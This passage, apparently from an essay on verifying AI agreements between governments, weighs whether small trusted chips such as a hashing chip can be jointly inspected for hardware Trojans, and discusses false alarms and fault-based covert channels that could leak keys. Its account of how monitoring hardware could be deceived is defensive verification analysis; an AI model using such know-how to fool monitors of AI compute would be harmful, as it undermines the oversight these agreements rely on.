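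The nuclear record is a serious warning for AI, but it does not prove that such a check is impossible. Nearly all the earlier prototypes used commercial processors or programmable chips, often with proprietary designs, so their builders had no reference to inspect them against. The record shows how hard it is to trust a chip that nobody designed for inspection, but it is weaker evidence about a small open chip whose layout both governments have had from the start.

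### How large the trusted chip has to be

Much of the disagreement is about how small a trusted chip can be and still do a useful job. A 6502 is far too slow to monitor a data centre. The Apple IIe, which is built around a 6502, needs about 50 millionths of a second to take in one 8-bit reading, or about 160,000 bits a second. A fast network link carries 400 billion bits a second, about 2.5 million times as much.

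A chip that only computes hashes could keep up without being very large. A common version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, takes in 1,088 bits at a time and scrambles them in 24 rounds. A circuit that completes one round per tick at a billion ticks a second can process

1,088 ÷ 24 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 45 billion bits a second

so nine copies could handle the link. At roughly 50,000 gates each, that makes 450,000 gates, plus some more for handling the traffic. The 90-nanometre chip in the Bochum experiment had almost exactly that many cells. The team photographed it from the back in 34 hours and found all ten changes. By ZEISS's figure, its fastest machine would need about four minutes per layer.

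This is a rough estimate, and a slower manufacturing process would need more copies of the circuit. Inspectors would also have to check the wiring, which the Bochum team didn't do. Even so, a hashing chip is about the size that public research can already inspect. Two governments that agreed on its design could also exclude look-alike cells before ordering it.

| Trusted part | What it does | Size | Could both sides check it? |
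|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitter | Copies a light signal | No transistors | Yes, with a microscope |
| MOS 6502 | Compares two radiation measurements | About 4,200 transistors | Yes, with a microscope, if they open samples |
| Hashing chip | Records what crossed a network link | Roughly 450,000 gates | Plausibly, on an old process with an open layout |
| Security blocks in an accelerator | Stop unlicensed use | Tiny blocks, but any path around them counts | Only by inspecting the whole accelerator |
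| AI accelerator | Reruns a model | Tens of billions of transistors or more | Not with current methods |

A trusted hashing chip can fix a record of the traffic so that the owner can't change it later, but checking whether the traffic came from an approved model takes an accelerator. Cankaya also points out that the parts that turn light into bits contain sophisticated signal processors, and that securing these takes years even for a government that trusts nobody else's processors. If such a processor sends the hashing chip false bits, the chip will record them.

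Cankaya is therefore right that nobody should wait for a mutually trusted accelerator, but the advice seems too strong for the smallest chips. It rests partly on Trojans that alter only a chip's doping, which the paper describes as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Researchers made such changes visible in 2014. Their method takes many images, but far fewer for a chip of two square millimetres than for an accelerator. A jointly inspected hashing chip could be used alongside the separately trusted ones, so that a missed Trojan in one device wouldn't be enough to deceive either side.

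Ilhan and colleagues reviewed the defences against tampering from design through manufacturing and found that none is sufficient alone. They recommend several layers of protection, with the most assurance for the chips whose corruption would do the most harm. In a monitoring system, those would be the taps and the small chips that compare results. The accelerators that rerun the models could undergo cheaper tests, since other computers check their answers.

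They also recommend neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets, because chip makers reveal so little. Such an authority could hold layouts that neither government is allowed to see, but it would need its own microscopes and staff whom both sides accept. For a small open chip, the two governments could inspect samples together without such an authority.

### What to do about an alarm

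False alarms could also undermine an inspection regime. The Bochum software raised 136 of them on the 90-nanometre chip. A company's engineer can dismiss such alarms in an afternoon, but a rival government might read each one as evidence of sabotage. It might also suspect the other side of blaming dust for a real change. The two sides could settle such doubts by jointly checking the same spots on a second chip from the same lot.

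Software errors and random bit flips in the monitoring system would cause some mismatches even when nobody is cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to measure how often this happens before the agreement takes effect, and to settle in advance how much each must disclose when a mismatch remains unexplained. The agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as cheating, but a party can cheat safely if the others always accept "malfunction" as an answer.

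The parties also need a limit on faults, because a device's deliberate faults can be used to send information. According to Cankaya, each deliberate fault can leak one bit. At one fault a week, stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take almost five years. The timing of a fault could carry more than one bit, so the parties would have to control when the system sends messages as well as count its faults.
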